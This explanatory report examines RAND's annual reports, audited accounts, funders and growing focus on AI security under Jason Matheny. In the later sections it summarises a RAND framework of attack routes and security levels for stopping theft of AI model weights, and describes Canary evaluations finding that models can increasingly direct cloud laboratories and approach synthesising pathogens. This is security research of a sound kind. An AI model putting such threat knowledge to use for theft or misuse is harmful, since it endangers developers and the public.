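# The RAND Annual Report and what it shows about RAND's turn to AI security

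## What the RAND Annual Report is and which documents to read with it

The RAND Annual Report presents the main achievements of RAND, a large American nonprofit research organisation, to its supporters and the public. RAND studies defence, health, education and many other fields, mostly for governments. Part of its work concerns AI security, which means protecting advanced AI systems from theft and misuse, and protecting countries from threats that AI makes worse. The annual report alone is not enough to establish who pays for this work, whether the funders steer it, or how much priority RAND gives it under Jason Matheny, its president since July 2022. Readers also need RAND's audited accounts, tax return and list of funders, all of which RAND publishes.

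### RAND and its federal research centres

RAND began in 1946 as Project RAND, a research effort backed by the U.S. Army Air Forces, and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. The name is a contraction of "research and development". Its legal name is still the RAND Corporation, but it now leaves out "Corporation" because people have come to associate the word with profit-making companies.

RAND is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the U.S. tax code. According to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*, it is a "publicly supported" organisation rather than a private foundation, which is usually funded by one person, family or company. It controls subsidiaries in Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Australia. It also runs a graduate school, and describes the school's doctoral programme in public policy as the oldest and largest in the United States.

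Requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine what RAND studies, according to its answers to common questions, while gifts and a modest endowment pay for projects too new or too urgent to attract a client. This makes RAND's priorities harder to infer from its output. A subject may take up more of that output because an agency bought more studies of it or because RAND's leaders spent discretionary money on it, and the finished studies look much the same either way.

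Much of the government work goes through federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which private organisations run for a government sponsor over the long term. Julie Bowen, general counsel of MITRE, another nonprofit that runs FFRDCs, explains the terms in MITRE's *FFRDCs—A Primer* (2025). An FFRDC gets special access to government data and resources. In exchange, it must be free of organisational conflicts of interest and may not compete with industry for government work, except for the right to run an FFRDC.

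RAND operates four of these centres, all of which produce studies and analysis:

- Project AIR FORCE, which dates from 1946 and works for the Air Force.
- The Arroyo Center, the Army's only FFRDC for studies and analysis. It started in 1982 at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena and joined RAND in 1985.
- The National Defense Research Institute, which works for the Office of the Secretary of War (until 2025, of Defense), the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the defence agencies, the Navy and the Marine Corps.
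- The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which works for the Department of Homeland Security.

Global and Emerging Risks, the research division that houses RAND's work on AI security, is not one of the four.

### What the annual report is for

According to RAND's *Annual Report* web page, the reports "highlight the greatest accomplishments of the previous year" for donors, members, friends and the public. An organisation that hopes its donors will give again has much more reason to show them a study that changed a policy or saved money than a study that nobody read or a proposal that a sponsor turned down. Being selective in this way is not improper, but readers don't see what RAND left out.

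RAND has sometimes been open about selecting what goes into its annual report. It built the 2003 edition around ten ways in which, by its own account, its long view of policymaking had made it valuable that year (RAND, 2004). It is unclear how many other examples RAND considered and left out.

RAND's 2002 edition is a typical example. It opens with a letter from the chairman, Ronald Olson, and the president, James Thomson, followed by chapters on twelve research units. The letter presented RAND as becoming a global institution and gave two new ventures as the best examples, a redesign of Qatar's school system and a centre on health security. Olson and Thomson wrote that the Qatari work could become a model for education reform throughout the Middle East. Readers in 2003 could learn from the letter what RAND's leaders wanted people to notice, but it was too early to know whether Qatari pupils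 would learn more.

The report also includes bad news for sponsors. In the same edition, the Arroyo Center described its simulations of the aircraft that the Army had in mind for flying forces over enemy lines. It found the aircraft so large and slow that optically guided and heat-seeking weapons could hit them even at low altitude. Another Arroyo study found that key assignments for infantry and armour officers involved less tactical training than before. RAND evidently counted this unwelcome advice to the Army as an achievement. The selection favours work that RAND can present as useful, which can include work that doesn't flatter the sponsor who paid for it.

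A topic's appearance in the report is decent evidence that RAND wanted its supporters to see it. A topic's absence is weaker evidence, partly because RAND does some classified research that it cannot show to the public. Prominence is also a poor guide to a project's size, since a small project with a striking result can fill a page. RAND (2025) introduced the 2024 edition with three striking results: billions of dollars saved for the government in COVID-relief overcharges, a cheap way to prevent childhood deaths from diarrhoea, and a framework for securing AI systems. The sentence listing them does not show how many researchers worked on each.

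### How to identify an edition

RAND uses the prefix CP for its corporate publications, which are brochures, newsletters and other material about RAND itself. Older annual reports are numbered CP-1 followed by the year, as in CP-1-2003 and CP-1-2019. After the 2019 edition, RAND switched to CP-A1065 with a running suffix. The 2023 edition, a 44-page brochure, is CP-A1065-4, and the 2024 edition is CP-A1065-5. These suffixes fit a count that starts with the 2020 edition.

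Each edition is named for the year it covers and comes out the following year. RAND published the 2017 edition on 9 April 2018 (RAND, 2018), the 2018 edition on 8 April 2019 (RAND, 2019), and the 2019 edition on 1 April 2020 (RAND, 2020). The 2003 edition came out later in the year, on 8 June 2004, and the 2024 edition came out earlier, on 29 January 2025.

If RAND had followed that pattern, it would have published a 2025 edition in the first half of 2026. Searches by title and by the likely next number, CP-A1065-6, found none, so the 2024 report is the latest edition located as of early December 2026. The series may still be continuing, since RAND may have published the 2025 edition under another title or number, or may be late. On its annual report page, RAND calls an old series of FFRDC reports "defunct" but does not use that word for the RAND-wide series.

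Some other publications are easy to mistake for the annual report. Michael Rich, Matheny's predecessor as president, wrote year-end reviews. His review of 2021, in *RAND's Impact* (Rich, 2022), is numbered CP-A1067-2, which differs by one digit from the annual report's series number. In January 2026 RAND's newsletter, *Policy Currents*, promoted a "2025 RAND wrap-up" of the year's research, which is also not the missing 2025 edition.

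The FFRDCs also have their own annual reports. RAND keeps those up to 2012 in the defunct series and later ones in its corporate publications series, alongside the RAND-wide report. RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center* (2024) covers 2022 and 2023, with project highlights, a preview of coming work and a list of the centre's public publications. The Arroyo Center's 2021 report covers studies for the Army, and in it RAND cites the Army's renewal of the centre's contract as a sign of success. These reports are useful for finding out what one sponsor bought, but they are a poor substitute for the RAND-wide report on questions about RAND as a whole, and especially about divisions outside the FFRDCs.

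### What the other three documents add

RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) are its audited accounts. RAND (2026) has also released its Form 990, the public tax return that American nonprofits file each year. RAND lists its funders on a web page, *How We're Funded*. In the table, FY stands for fiscal year, which at RAND runs from 1 October to 30 September, so FY2025 ended on 30 September 2025.

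| Document | What a reader can learn from it | What is missing | Newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's annual report | Which results RAND wants people to notice | Failures; the size of each programme | 2024 edition, 29 January 2025 (latest located) |
| RAND's audited financial statements | Income, spending, restrictions on gifts | Names of donors; spending by subject | FY2025, 20 April 2026 |
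| RAND's Form 990 | Leaders' pay, governance, tax disclosures | Names of donors, in the public copy | FY2025, 14 July 2026 |
| RAND's funders page | Income by source; names of larger funders | The amount and purpose of each funder's money | FY2025, page updated October 2026 |

The financial statements are the most trustworthy source on RAND's money because independent auditors examined them. In their report of 10 April 2026, the auditors concluded that the statements present RAND's finances fairly "in all material respects". They note that their audit provides reasonable assurance but not a guarantee, and they gave no opinion on how well RAND's internal controls work.

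The accounts sort RAND's net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) by the restrictions donors place on them. Some money has no restrictions, some is for a stated purpose or period, and some must be kept permanently, with RAND generally using only the investment income. If RAND spends a gift on its stated purpose in the year it receives it, it reports the gift as unrestricted, so the unrestricted column includes some money that came with instructions. RAND counts a firm promise as income in the year the donor makes it, even if the cash will arrive over several years, so a sudden jump in contributions may be one long pledge. If a promise has conditions, RAND records it only once it has substantially met them.

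The main statement lists spending on only two lines, one for research and one for management, general costs and fundraising. It has no line for AI or any other subject. Donors are not named either, though RAND discloses in the notes that a single donor accounted for most of the gifts still owed to it at the end of FY2025.

RAND replaces each version of the accounts with the next at the same web address, so collecting figures for several years takes some care. Each version covers two years. The FY2025 version supersedes CP-A1263-5, and an earlier one, CP-A1263-4, covered FY2023 and FY2022. RAND has since restated its FY2024 figures to correct an error, so the newest version is the one to use for that year. However, a table in that version's notes has a different FY2024 total for contracts and grants from the main statement, perhaps because the table was not updated after the correction.

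RAND's Form 990 describes how it governs itself and what it pays its leaders. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that hosts the returns of American nonprofits, has the text of an earlier return. In it, RAND reported a governing board of 24 voting members, 18 of them independent, and 2,296 employees in calendar year 2022. On the form, an "independent" member is roughly one who takes no pay from the organisation as an employee and has no reportable business dealings with it. Such a member may still have ties to a funder.

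The tax authority labels the form by the year in which the fiscal year begins, so RAND's FY2025 return is on the 2024 form. The form covers only the organisation that files it, whereas the audited accounts include RAND Europe and RAND Australia, so the totals may differ. The public copy does not name RAND's donors, because charities that are not private foundations may withhold donors' names.

Readers have to go to RAND's funders page for names. It lists clients whose projects active in FY2025 came to at least $100,000, and grantmakers and donors whose support that year reached the same sum. It separates donors who made unrestricted gifts from those who made directed ones. RAND doesn't list the amount for each funder, so readers can't tell a funder of $100,000 from one of many millions. The page does break income down by type of source, but only after subtracting subcontracts and research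 that RAND initiated itself, so its total differs from the one in the accounts.

In a disclosure to Congress, RAND (2022) referred readers to its annual reports for a list of donors, grantmakers and clients. The current web page covers only one fiscal year, so older reports may be the most convenient record of who was paying RAND before then.

The annual report and the accounts may cover different months. If the 2024 annual report, the newest located, follows the calendar year, its first nine months fall in FY2024 and its last three in FY2025. The newest accounts, for FY2025, would then mostly cover a period after that report. The restated FY2024 column is therefore a better match for a story from the 2024 edition than the FY2025 gift total.

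## How to tell what priority RAND gives AI security

RAND has made AI security more prominent since Jason Matheny became president in July 2022. The annual reports are weak evidence of this. Matheny's statements are better evidence, and changes to RAND's organisation under him are better still.

### What successive editions feature

RAND's summary of the 2024 edition highlights three achievements, including a framework for protecting influential AI systems. Its summary of the 2023 edition does not mention AI. Someone who compared only these two summaries might think that AI had become a much higher priority for RAND within a year.

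The summary of RAND's *2023 Annual Report* can't show what priority RAND gave AI security, because it names no research projects. It refers in general terms to health, education, national security and public safety, and stresses the importance of philanthropic support. RAND used almost exactly the same words for the 2019 edition, more than two years before Matheny arrived. The 2023 summary also omits Ukraine and opioids, which RAND was certainly working on that year.

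The stress on philanthropy probably reflects fundraising. The 2019 edition is subtitled *Tomorrow Demands Today*, the name of a fundraising campaign that RAND launched in March 2020, a few weeks before publishing the edition. The campaign had ended by the time the 2024 edition came out, and that edition's summary lists results instead of praising donors.

The summaries are too short to compare further, so the presidents' year-end letters have to substitute for the full text of the annual reports. The letters are separate publications, and the annual reports may feature other projects. But the letters come from the head of the organisation and cover the same years.

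Rich, Matheny's predecessor, reviewed RAND's 2018 work by a demanding standard. He looked first for research on issues near the top of the policy agenda, then for results that reached decision-makers and the public, and finally for findings that led directly to better policy. The three main sections of his review contain 13 examples, from a recovery plan for Puerto Rico to savings on the Army's spare parts. None is about AI, and the closest is advice to the Library of Congress on two-factor authentication. RAND may still have done AI research in 2018, since work in a young field with few policies to change would have had difficulty meeting Rich's standard.

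Five years later, AI was prominent. RAND's newsletter *Looking Back on the Big Policy Stories of 2023* (2023) promoted Matheny's letter for that year with three examples of the work he discussed: the Israel-Hamas war, AI and climate change. AI is one of nine themes in the letter for 2024, which RAND (2024) published that December. The letter also mentions AI under China, where it describes research on how Beijing could use AI to manipulate social media, and under education, where it reports that very few teachers regularly used AI for work.

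Counting every mention of AI greatly overstates the priority RAND gives AI security. The AI section of the 2024 letter mentions about a dozen pieces of work, and by a rough count half of them concern security: protecting AI models from theft, testing models by attacking them, the combination of machine learning with gene editing, and threats to critical infrastructure, the financial system and reliable information. The other half includes a guide to strengthening the government's AI workforce, primers on AI governance and a popular study of why so many AI projects fail.

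OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after Matheny started as RAND's president, and a policy institute under almost any president would have written more about AI in 2023 than in 2018. What he said before that release is therefore especially useful for judging how much of the change was due to him.

### What Matheny said he wanted

Matheny studied biological threats before he turned to AI. He was working on HIV prevention in India when he learned that scientists had synthesised the polio virus in a test tube. According to RAND's profile of him, *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), the news led him to study the risks of biotechnology. He then joined IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, to work on detecting biological weapons, and became its director in 2015. He later founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University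 think tank on AI and other new technologies. In 2021 he joined the White House to lead policy on technology and national security.

RAND published the profile in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It listed three priorities for the new president: making democracies more competitive, preventing technological disaster, and countering "Truth Decay", RAND's name for the diminishing role of facts and analysis in public life. The list does not name AI. As an example of what worried him about technology, Matheny said that anyone could synthesise a new virus for $100,000, while a vaccine cost more than $1 billion to develop, and "we don't know how to fix that." He hoped that future historians would remember him for reducing the risk of human extinction, even by a tiny fraction of a percent.

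So preventing catastrophes caused by technology was a stated aim from the start, and AI security fits within it. But the profile doesn't show that AI was his top priority in 2022, and if anything it suggests that biology was.

Matheny gave AI more weight in public the following year. On 28 February 2023, he told the House intelligence committee that synthetic biology and AI were two threats that deserved more attention (RAND, 2023). He warned that AI could help people create new cyber weapons and spread disinformation on an unprecedented scale. He proposed six steps for the intelligence agencies, including finding hundreds of leading private-sector scientists and engineers who could get security clearances and advise the government. He also said that RAND was significantly expanding its research in key areas, but his examples were China and tools for economic and technology strategy.

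Eight days later, Matheny testified about AI alone to a Senate committee, in RAND's *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023). A RAND newsletter item that appears to be about this testimony listed the design of advanced biological weapons among the dangers, along with cyber weapons and disinformation, and mentioned eight recommended actions. Matheny's older worry about engineered viruses had become part of his case about AI.

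However, a president's aims do not automatically become RAND's research. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, a 2023 interview by Jordan Schneider, Matheny said that most RAND researchers "self-organize", choosing their own projects with little direction from above. He said that staff working on AI, biosecurity and Taiwan felt an urgency like that of RAND's early nuclear strategists, some of whom had turned down pensions because they didn't expect to live to retirement.

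A president can more directly influence whom RAND hires and which units it sets up. Matheny said hiring and promotion were among the most important decisions an organisation makes, and mentioned a new fellowship in technology and security policy. Fellows would choose how to spend about 80 percent of their time and spend the rest on analysis for policymakers. Few research jobs offer that much freedom, and RAND was offering it in the field Matheny knew best.

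### What RAND has built

Matheny also told Schneider that an organisation like RAND has to be very careful about changing its structure, because doing so affects 2,000 people's lives and takes effort to undo. So a new division is much better evidence of priority than a page in a brochure.

RAND (2024) announced in November 2024 that its largest ever fundraising campaign, Tomorrow Demands Today, had raised $466 million. During the campaign, RAND established the Global and Emerging Risks division and 18 new centres, institutes and endowed or named positions. Matheny deserves only part of the credit, because RAND launched the campaign 28 months before he took over and he led RAND for only about half of it.

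The fundraising campaign was not mainly for AI. The money also went to research on economic mobility, China and gun policy, and to the graduate school. In its announcement, RAND singled out several gifts, including ones for veterans' policy, housing and the middle class, but none for AI.

One of the campaign's official priorities does resemble Matheny's own language, though. On a campaign page headed *We must govern emerging technologies and guard against existential risks* (risks to humanity's survival), RAND described the present as "an especially fragile moment in history". Matheny had spoken of "an especially fragile moment right now" in the 2022 profile. The page also mentions the same three dangers as his testimony: lethal pathogens, new cyber weapons and mass disinformation. The page is undated, but RAND probably wrote or revised it after he arrived. If so, he redirected part of a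 campaign he had inherited.

Global and Emerging Risks has since become an established part of RAND. RAND's website lists it as one of seven US research divisions, alongside Health and Project AIR FORCE, but doesn't show their relative sizes.

The division began with two centres, the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center. Their work now continues in the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, or RAND CAST. RAND lists eight research areas for it:

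- AI security, which covers protecting advanced AI systems and assessing what they can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence.
- "AIxBio", the risks and benefits of combining AI with biotechnology.
- Bioresilience, meaning society's ability to detect and withstand biological catastrophes.
- Mirror biology, which concerns a possible form of life built from mirror-image molecules that could endanger people, animals and plants.
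- Compute, the processing power that advanced AI needs and how governments could use it as a tool of policy.
- The energy needs of AI.
- Legal and policy options for governing technology.
- AI analysts, which are AI systems that RAND is developing to do the centre's own research.

Biology is still a large part of the centre's work, as Matheny's career would suggest. But the centre's name now starts with AI and leaves out biology, so RAND evidently wants outsiders to see AI as the main subject.

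According to RAND, CAST's researchers initiate much of their work independently, with support from donors. The centre's work is therefore better evidence of RAND's own priorities than a study commissioned by a federal agency, although RAND can only pursue priorities that a donor will fund.

CAST also runs Canary, a joint initiative with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Canary's staff test whether such models could help someone misuse biology. In RAND's interview *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), CAST's director, Sella Nevo, said the models "couldn't really do much" when the evaluations began about three years earlier. By July 2026, he said, they could work with cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments ordered remotely, to design and make various potentially concerning products with no human involved. They were also getting closer to synthesising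 pathogens on their own. Nevo thought that improving the tests mattered even more than any one finding. His team had shown, for instance, that testing models as agents, which can take a series of actions by themselves, revealed abilities that earlier tests had missed.

With Canary, RAND's staff now test AI themselves as well as advising governments about it. Rich's 2018 review did not feature this kind of work.

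### The featured example: *Securing AI Model Weights*

The AI framework in the 2024 edition is almost certainly the one in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo and colleagues published at RAND in May 2024. Weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it, and can strip out its safeguards. Nevo and colleagues asked how the developers of the most advanced models could prevent such theft.

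*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 routes of attack and sorts them into nine categories. Not every attacker can use every route, so the report also distinguishes attackers by skill and resources, from amateurs to the most capable states. It then proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Security level | What it should usually withstand |
|---|---|
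| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The scale makes security promises easier to check. A company that aims for level 4 is saying it intends to stop routine attacks by most foreign intelligence services, which is more specific than calling its security "strong". Level 5, the highest, assumes the same sort of attacker and differs mostly in that the attacker has made this particular theft a priority and will spend accordingly.

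In his letter for 2024, Matheny wrote that the work had "already helped shape frameworks at several leading AI labs." He did not name the labs, but at least one lab's own document supports his claim. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, used RAND's numbered levels to recommend security for its models, with higher levels for more worrying capabilities. This is direct evidence of influence, since the company could easily have devised its own scale.

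The framework comes from only one lab and states that lab's intentions. A company that cites a RAND level shows that it found the scale useful, but outsiders still can't tell whether its defences would hold against the attackers in question. By Rich's standard from 2018, the work had clearly reached decision-makers, but it is much more difficult to establish from public documents whether it has made any model harder to steal.

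RAND has since made a broader claim, crediting Nevo in its introduction to the July 2026 interview with a security standard "now used in many frontier AI labs", again without naming any. It has also kept working on the subject. Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation* page, which catalogues RAND's publications, lists an October 2025 report on governance approaches to securing frontier AI. Nevo said in the interview that CAST had more recently given the US government and AI labs recommendations for building data centres that could withstand attacks by even the most capable states, the problem that level 5 describes. He called this extremely difficult because such states can spend billions of dollars and combine digital attacks with physical ones and with help from insiders.

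The levels may also be getting harder to reach. Nevo expected that AI models able to carry out an entire cyberattack without a skilled operator might become widely available within a year, and that attackers would benefit before defenders caught up. If he is right, a criminal gang could soon attack with a skill that only states had in 2024, and defences that met level 3 when RAND published the scale would no longer meet it. A company that says it has reached a level should therefore also say when it last tested whether it meets that level.

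### How much of the featured work has nothing to do with AI

Two of the three achievements in RAND's summary of the 2024 edition have no apparent connection with AI. One concerns COVID-relief overcharges, and the other is a study that found health workers in India too rarely prescribed oral rehydration salts, a cheap treatment for childhood diarrhoea.

Matheny's letter for the same year is more lopsided, with eight of its nine themes mainly about subjects other than AI security. RAND's researchers found that more than 14 million Americans care for wounded, ill or injured service members and veterans, and that over 40 percent of Americans know someone who has died of a drug overdose. They also tracked homelessness in three Los Angeles neighbourhoods, examined how Russia uses gold to evade sanctions, and studied a programme for treating depression in Malawi. The effects of some of this work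 are easier to verify than those of the AI framework. For example, the American Medical Association urged changes in policy on the addiction medicine buprenorphine after a RAND study found that patients on higher doses went longer without a hospital stay or emergency room visit.

The letter opens with China, and Matheny wrote that RAND would "continue to make this topic a priority". The AI section comes fourth, and in it he wrote that RAND was continuing to build "a deep bench" of researchers.

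## How to trace who pays for RAND and for its AI work

The federal government still pays for most of RAND's work, but private giving has grown much faster since Matheny arrived. Most of the AI money that outsiders can trace comes from a few donors, the largest of which is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

### Income by source in FY2022 and FY2025

FY2022 is a convenient baseline because Matheny took over less than three months before the year ended. RAND's funders page now covers only FY2025, so the older figures have to come from a copy. InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation*, a profile on a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, includes the breakdown RAND had on its site in August 2023. The breakdown's 14 figures add up exactly to the stated total, so a copying error is unlikely.

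| Source of income | FY2022, $ million | Share | FY2025, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. federal agencies | 272.9 | 77% | 334.2 | 71% |
| Contributions | 14.2 | 4% | 59.2 | 13% |
| Foundations | 18.4 | 5% | 32.2 | 7% |
| Other nonprofits | 17.1 | 5% | 8.3 | 2% |
| State and local governments | 4.7 | 1% | 13.8 | 3% |
| Foreign governments and international NGOs | 13.6 | 4% | 11.8 | 3% |
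| Universities | 9.0 | 3% | 3.8 | 1% |
| Companies | 4.1 | 1% | 2.9 | 1% |
| Other | 2.2 | 1% | 3.5 | 1% |
| **Total** | **356.2** | | **469.7** | |

Federal agencies paid RAND $61.3 million more in FY2025 than in FY2022, an increase of 22 percent before adjusting for inflation. The Army, the Air Force, the health agencies, Homeland Security and the Secretary of War's office with its related agencies all paid more. The federal share fell because gifts grew much faster. Contributions more than quadrupled, and together with foundation money they grew by $58.8 million, almost as much as the federal increase.

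Part of this shift could come from changes in labeling. InfluenceWatch calls the gifts category "philanthropists" where RAND now has "contributions", and RAND may have moved some funders from "other nonprofits" to "foundations". These changes would not affect the combined total of the three private categories, which doubled from $49.7 million to $99.7 million and rose from 14 to 21 percent of income.

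The years in between are harder to fill in. For FY2023, InfluenceWatch gives only the totals from RAND's Form 990, with revenue of $467.2 million and "contributions" of $438.2 million. The form counts government grants as contributions, so the second figure has little to do with philanthropy. For FY2024, a copy of Wikipedia's article on RAND gives revenue of $514 million, of which $328 million was federal. That total matches the accounts before RAND corrected them, and it includes investment gains. These figures give a federal share of 64 percent, but the apparent sharp drop and recovery in FY2025 result only from a different denominator.

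### Why the audited accounts give different figures

In its audited accounts, RAND reports FY2025 revenue of $555.7 million, $86.0 million more than the total on its funders page. The larger figure includes $30.1 million in investment income and gains, for which the funders page has no category. The page also leaves out subcontracts and research that RAND initiated itself. RAND doesn't publish a reconciliation of the two figures, and readers can't make their own because the accounts combine subcontracts with professional services, at $60.8 million, and give no figure for RAND-initiated research.

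The two sources also differ on gifts. The accounts list contributions of $96.7 million in FY2025, up from $32.7 million the year before, while the funders page lists $59.2 million. Under accounting rules, RAND counts firm promises as income when donors make them, so it had not yet received much of the increase shown in the accounts.

According to the notes to RAND's accounts, donors owed it $26.3 million at the start of FY2025 and paid $18.1 million of that during the year. They owed $49.5 million at the end, so about $41 million of the year's $96.7 million in contributions was probably new promises that donors had not yet paid. RAND expected to collect about half of the $49.5 million within a year and the rest within five years.

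A steadier measure is the amount of gift money that became free to spend each year. It includes unrestricted contributions and older restricted gifts whose restrictions had been met or had expired. This amount rose from $33.4 million in FY2024 to $69.6 million in FY2025, so by this measure gifts doubled rather than tripled.

One unnamed donor accounted for about 68 percent, or roughly $35 million, of the promised money RAND was still owed at the end of FY2025.

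### What the accounts show about AI money

The closest item to an AI line in RAND's accounts is the balance of donor-restricted funds for Global and Emerging Risks, the division that houses RAND CAST. That balance grew from $8.6 million to $18.6 million during FY2025.

This balance is a poor measure of the division's budget because it includes only the money left at the end of the year, not gifts that RAND received and spent within the year. It also covers the division's work on both biology and AI. The balance does show that donors were committing money to the division faster than the division was spending it. But restricted funds for RAND's general support grew by much more, from $18.4 million to $42.2 million, and the division's $18.6 million is only about a tenth of everything RAND was holding for a stated purpose or period.

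### Which donors RAND names

RAND's funders page supplies names, though not amounts. Several of the donors for FY2025 have a known interest in risks from AI:

- Coefficient Giving, which RAND lists as the adviser behind an unrestricted gift from the National Philanthropic Trust.
- Longview, presumably Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on reducing catastrophic risks. Its gift was also unrestricted.
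- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded AI safety research for many years. His gift was directed to a purpose.
- Effektiv Spenden, a German charity that passes donations on to organisations it considers especially effective. Its gift was also directed.

Tallinn's gift is the easiest to match to a project. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*, an entry in a grant database, lists a gift from him of about $1 million in 2025 to one of the two centres that later became part of CAST. The database isn't conclusive evidence, but RAND's own donor list confirms that he gave at least $100,000.

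RAND's list does not identify some other donors. The National Philanthropic Trust appears a second time, under directed gifts and with no adviser named. Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable and DAFgiving360 also appear. All four manage donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts where a person recommends gifts and the manager pays them. Any of these entries may or may not include money for AI.

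Microsoft, through its Dutch business, is the only large AI developer among RAND's corporate clients, and the page does not show what Microsoft commissioned. All companies together supplied less than 1 percent of RAND's income in FY2025. Governments may well be paying for AI research through ordinary contracts. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology are both on the client list.

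### Open Philanthropy's gifts

Open Philanthropy published a short page for most of its gifts to RAND. Some of these pages are also on the website of Good Ventures, which pays for most of what Open Philanthropy recommends. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

The earliest gift found dates from April 2023, nine months after Matheny's arrival. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and he used it to launch a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by his work at IARPA, at Georgetown and in the White House, so it was backing Matheny at least as much as RAND.

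Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes a larger gift, made that October, in similar terms. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* cover the smaller gifts of those years. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* covers a gift for that centre, and an undated Open Philanthropy page covers one for biosecurity. The source for the gift for Canary, RAND's testing project with METR, is instead a database entry, Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, which reproduces what appears to be the funder's own description.

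| Date | Sum | Purpose | Left to Matheny's discretion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training programme in technology policy; research fund on emerging technology and security | Yes |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two, plus RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies | Yes |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme and research fund | Yes |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Yes |
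| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Yes |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary | Not described as such |
| Undated | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training | Yes |

These gifts come to $51 million, of which Open Philanthropy left $41 million to Matheny's discretion. The list is probably incomplete. Open Philanthropy's page for the $6 million gift mentions support from July 2024, which must be either the undated gift or one missing from the list. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a database built from American tax filings, lists nine grants from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024, totalling $39.3 million. That is more grants than Open Philanthropy's pages show for those years, although some of the nine may be instalments. The database goes back to 2020 and lists nothing from Good Ventures before 2023, so the money seems to have started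 under Matheny.

The largest single gift in the $51 million went to biosecurity, not AI. Open Philanthropy's page for its October 2023 gift, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, lists the entire $10.5 million under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but Matheny spent part of it on a graduate school and a China centre. Adding up the gifts Open Philanthropy classed as AI funding would therefore overstate what RAND spent on AI.

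Canary has also received money through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together behind large projects. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), it raised about $38 million for Canary in October 2024, of which about $17 million was for METR. The remaining $21 million or so, presumably mostly for RAND, would be twice Open Philanthropy's later gift to the same project.

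### Why the gifts and the accounts don't line up

These gifts are hard to match to the numbers in RAND's accounts. Restricted funds for Global and Emerging Risks rose by $10.0 million in FY2025, and Open Philanthropy promised $10 million for Canary in the last month of that year. The match may be a coincidence, because the rise is the net result of a year of gifts and spending. RAND may also have treated the Canary gift as conditional, in which case it would have counted little or none of it yet. At the end of FY2025, RAND had $20.4 million in conditional grants from foundations and other private sources that it had not yet recorded as income.

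The unnamed donor who owed RAND about $35 million is also hard to identify. None of the AI gifts found is large enough on its own to account for that debt. Coefficient Giving could have made other promises that it has not published, or the donor could have no interest in AI.

A reader who looks in only one column of RAND's accounts could also easily miss the money Open Philanthropy gave for Matheny to spend at his discretion. RAND's funders page lists Coefficient Giving's support as unrestricted, as one would expect, but the gifts dated October 2023 and April 2024 total $13.0 million, and RAND's unrestricted contributions for the whole of FY2024 were only $3.8 million. RAND must have recorded at least some of this money elsewhere, perhaps as restricted to a period, or in another year. It has since disclosed that it wrongly classed some earlier contributions as restricted to a purpose, but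 it did not say whose.

No document found gives RAND's total spending on AI. Federal AI studies are mixed in with other contracts, discretionary gifts may be included in general support, and the restricted balance for Global and Emerging Risks also covers biology. The best available guide to scale is Open Philanthropy's $51 million, which is a large part of RAND's philanthropic funding but less than 4 percent of what RAND spent from FY2023 to FY2025.

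### How spending outran income

RAND's spending hardly grew in the four years before Matheny's first full year. According to the tax returns that InfluenceWatch lists, it rose from $364.1 million in FY2018 to $370.6 million in FY2022, then to $413.0 million in FY2023. In the audited accounts, which also include the foreign subsidiaries, spending was $464.5 million in FY2024 and $544.4 million in FY2025.

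The last of these increases, $79.9 million in a single year, is the most striking. More than half of it went on staff. Meanwhile income from contracts and grants, which pays for most of RAND's research, stayed at about $426 million. Within that total, work that clients bought under contract shrank from $353.1 million to $335.0 million, and grants made up the difference. (The FY2024 contract figure dates from before RAND's corrections, but those were too small to account for the fall.)

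RAND's total net assets still grew, from $495.6 million to $511.9 million, because donors added so much to the restricted funds, which RAND can't use for its general bills. On the unrestricted side, RAND went from a surplus of $26.8 million in FY2024 to a deficit of $13.3 million in FY2025, before a few smaller accounting items. About half of that swing came from unrealised investment gains, which were $20.4 million lower in FY2025. RAND was not close to running out of money. It had $100.9 million in cash and $209.8 million in investments that its board could release, and it took an extra distribution from those investments during the year.

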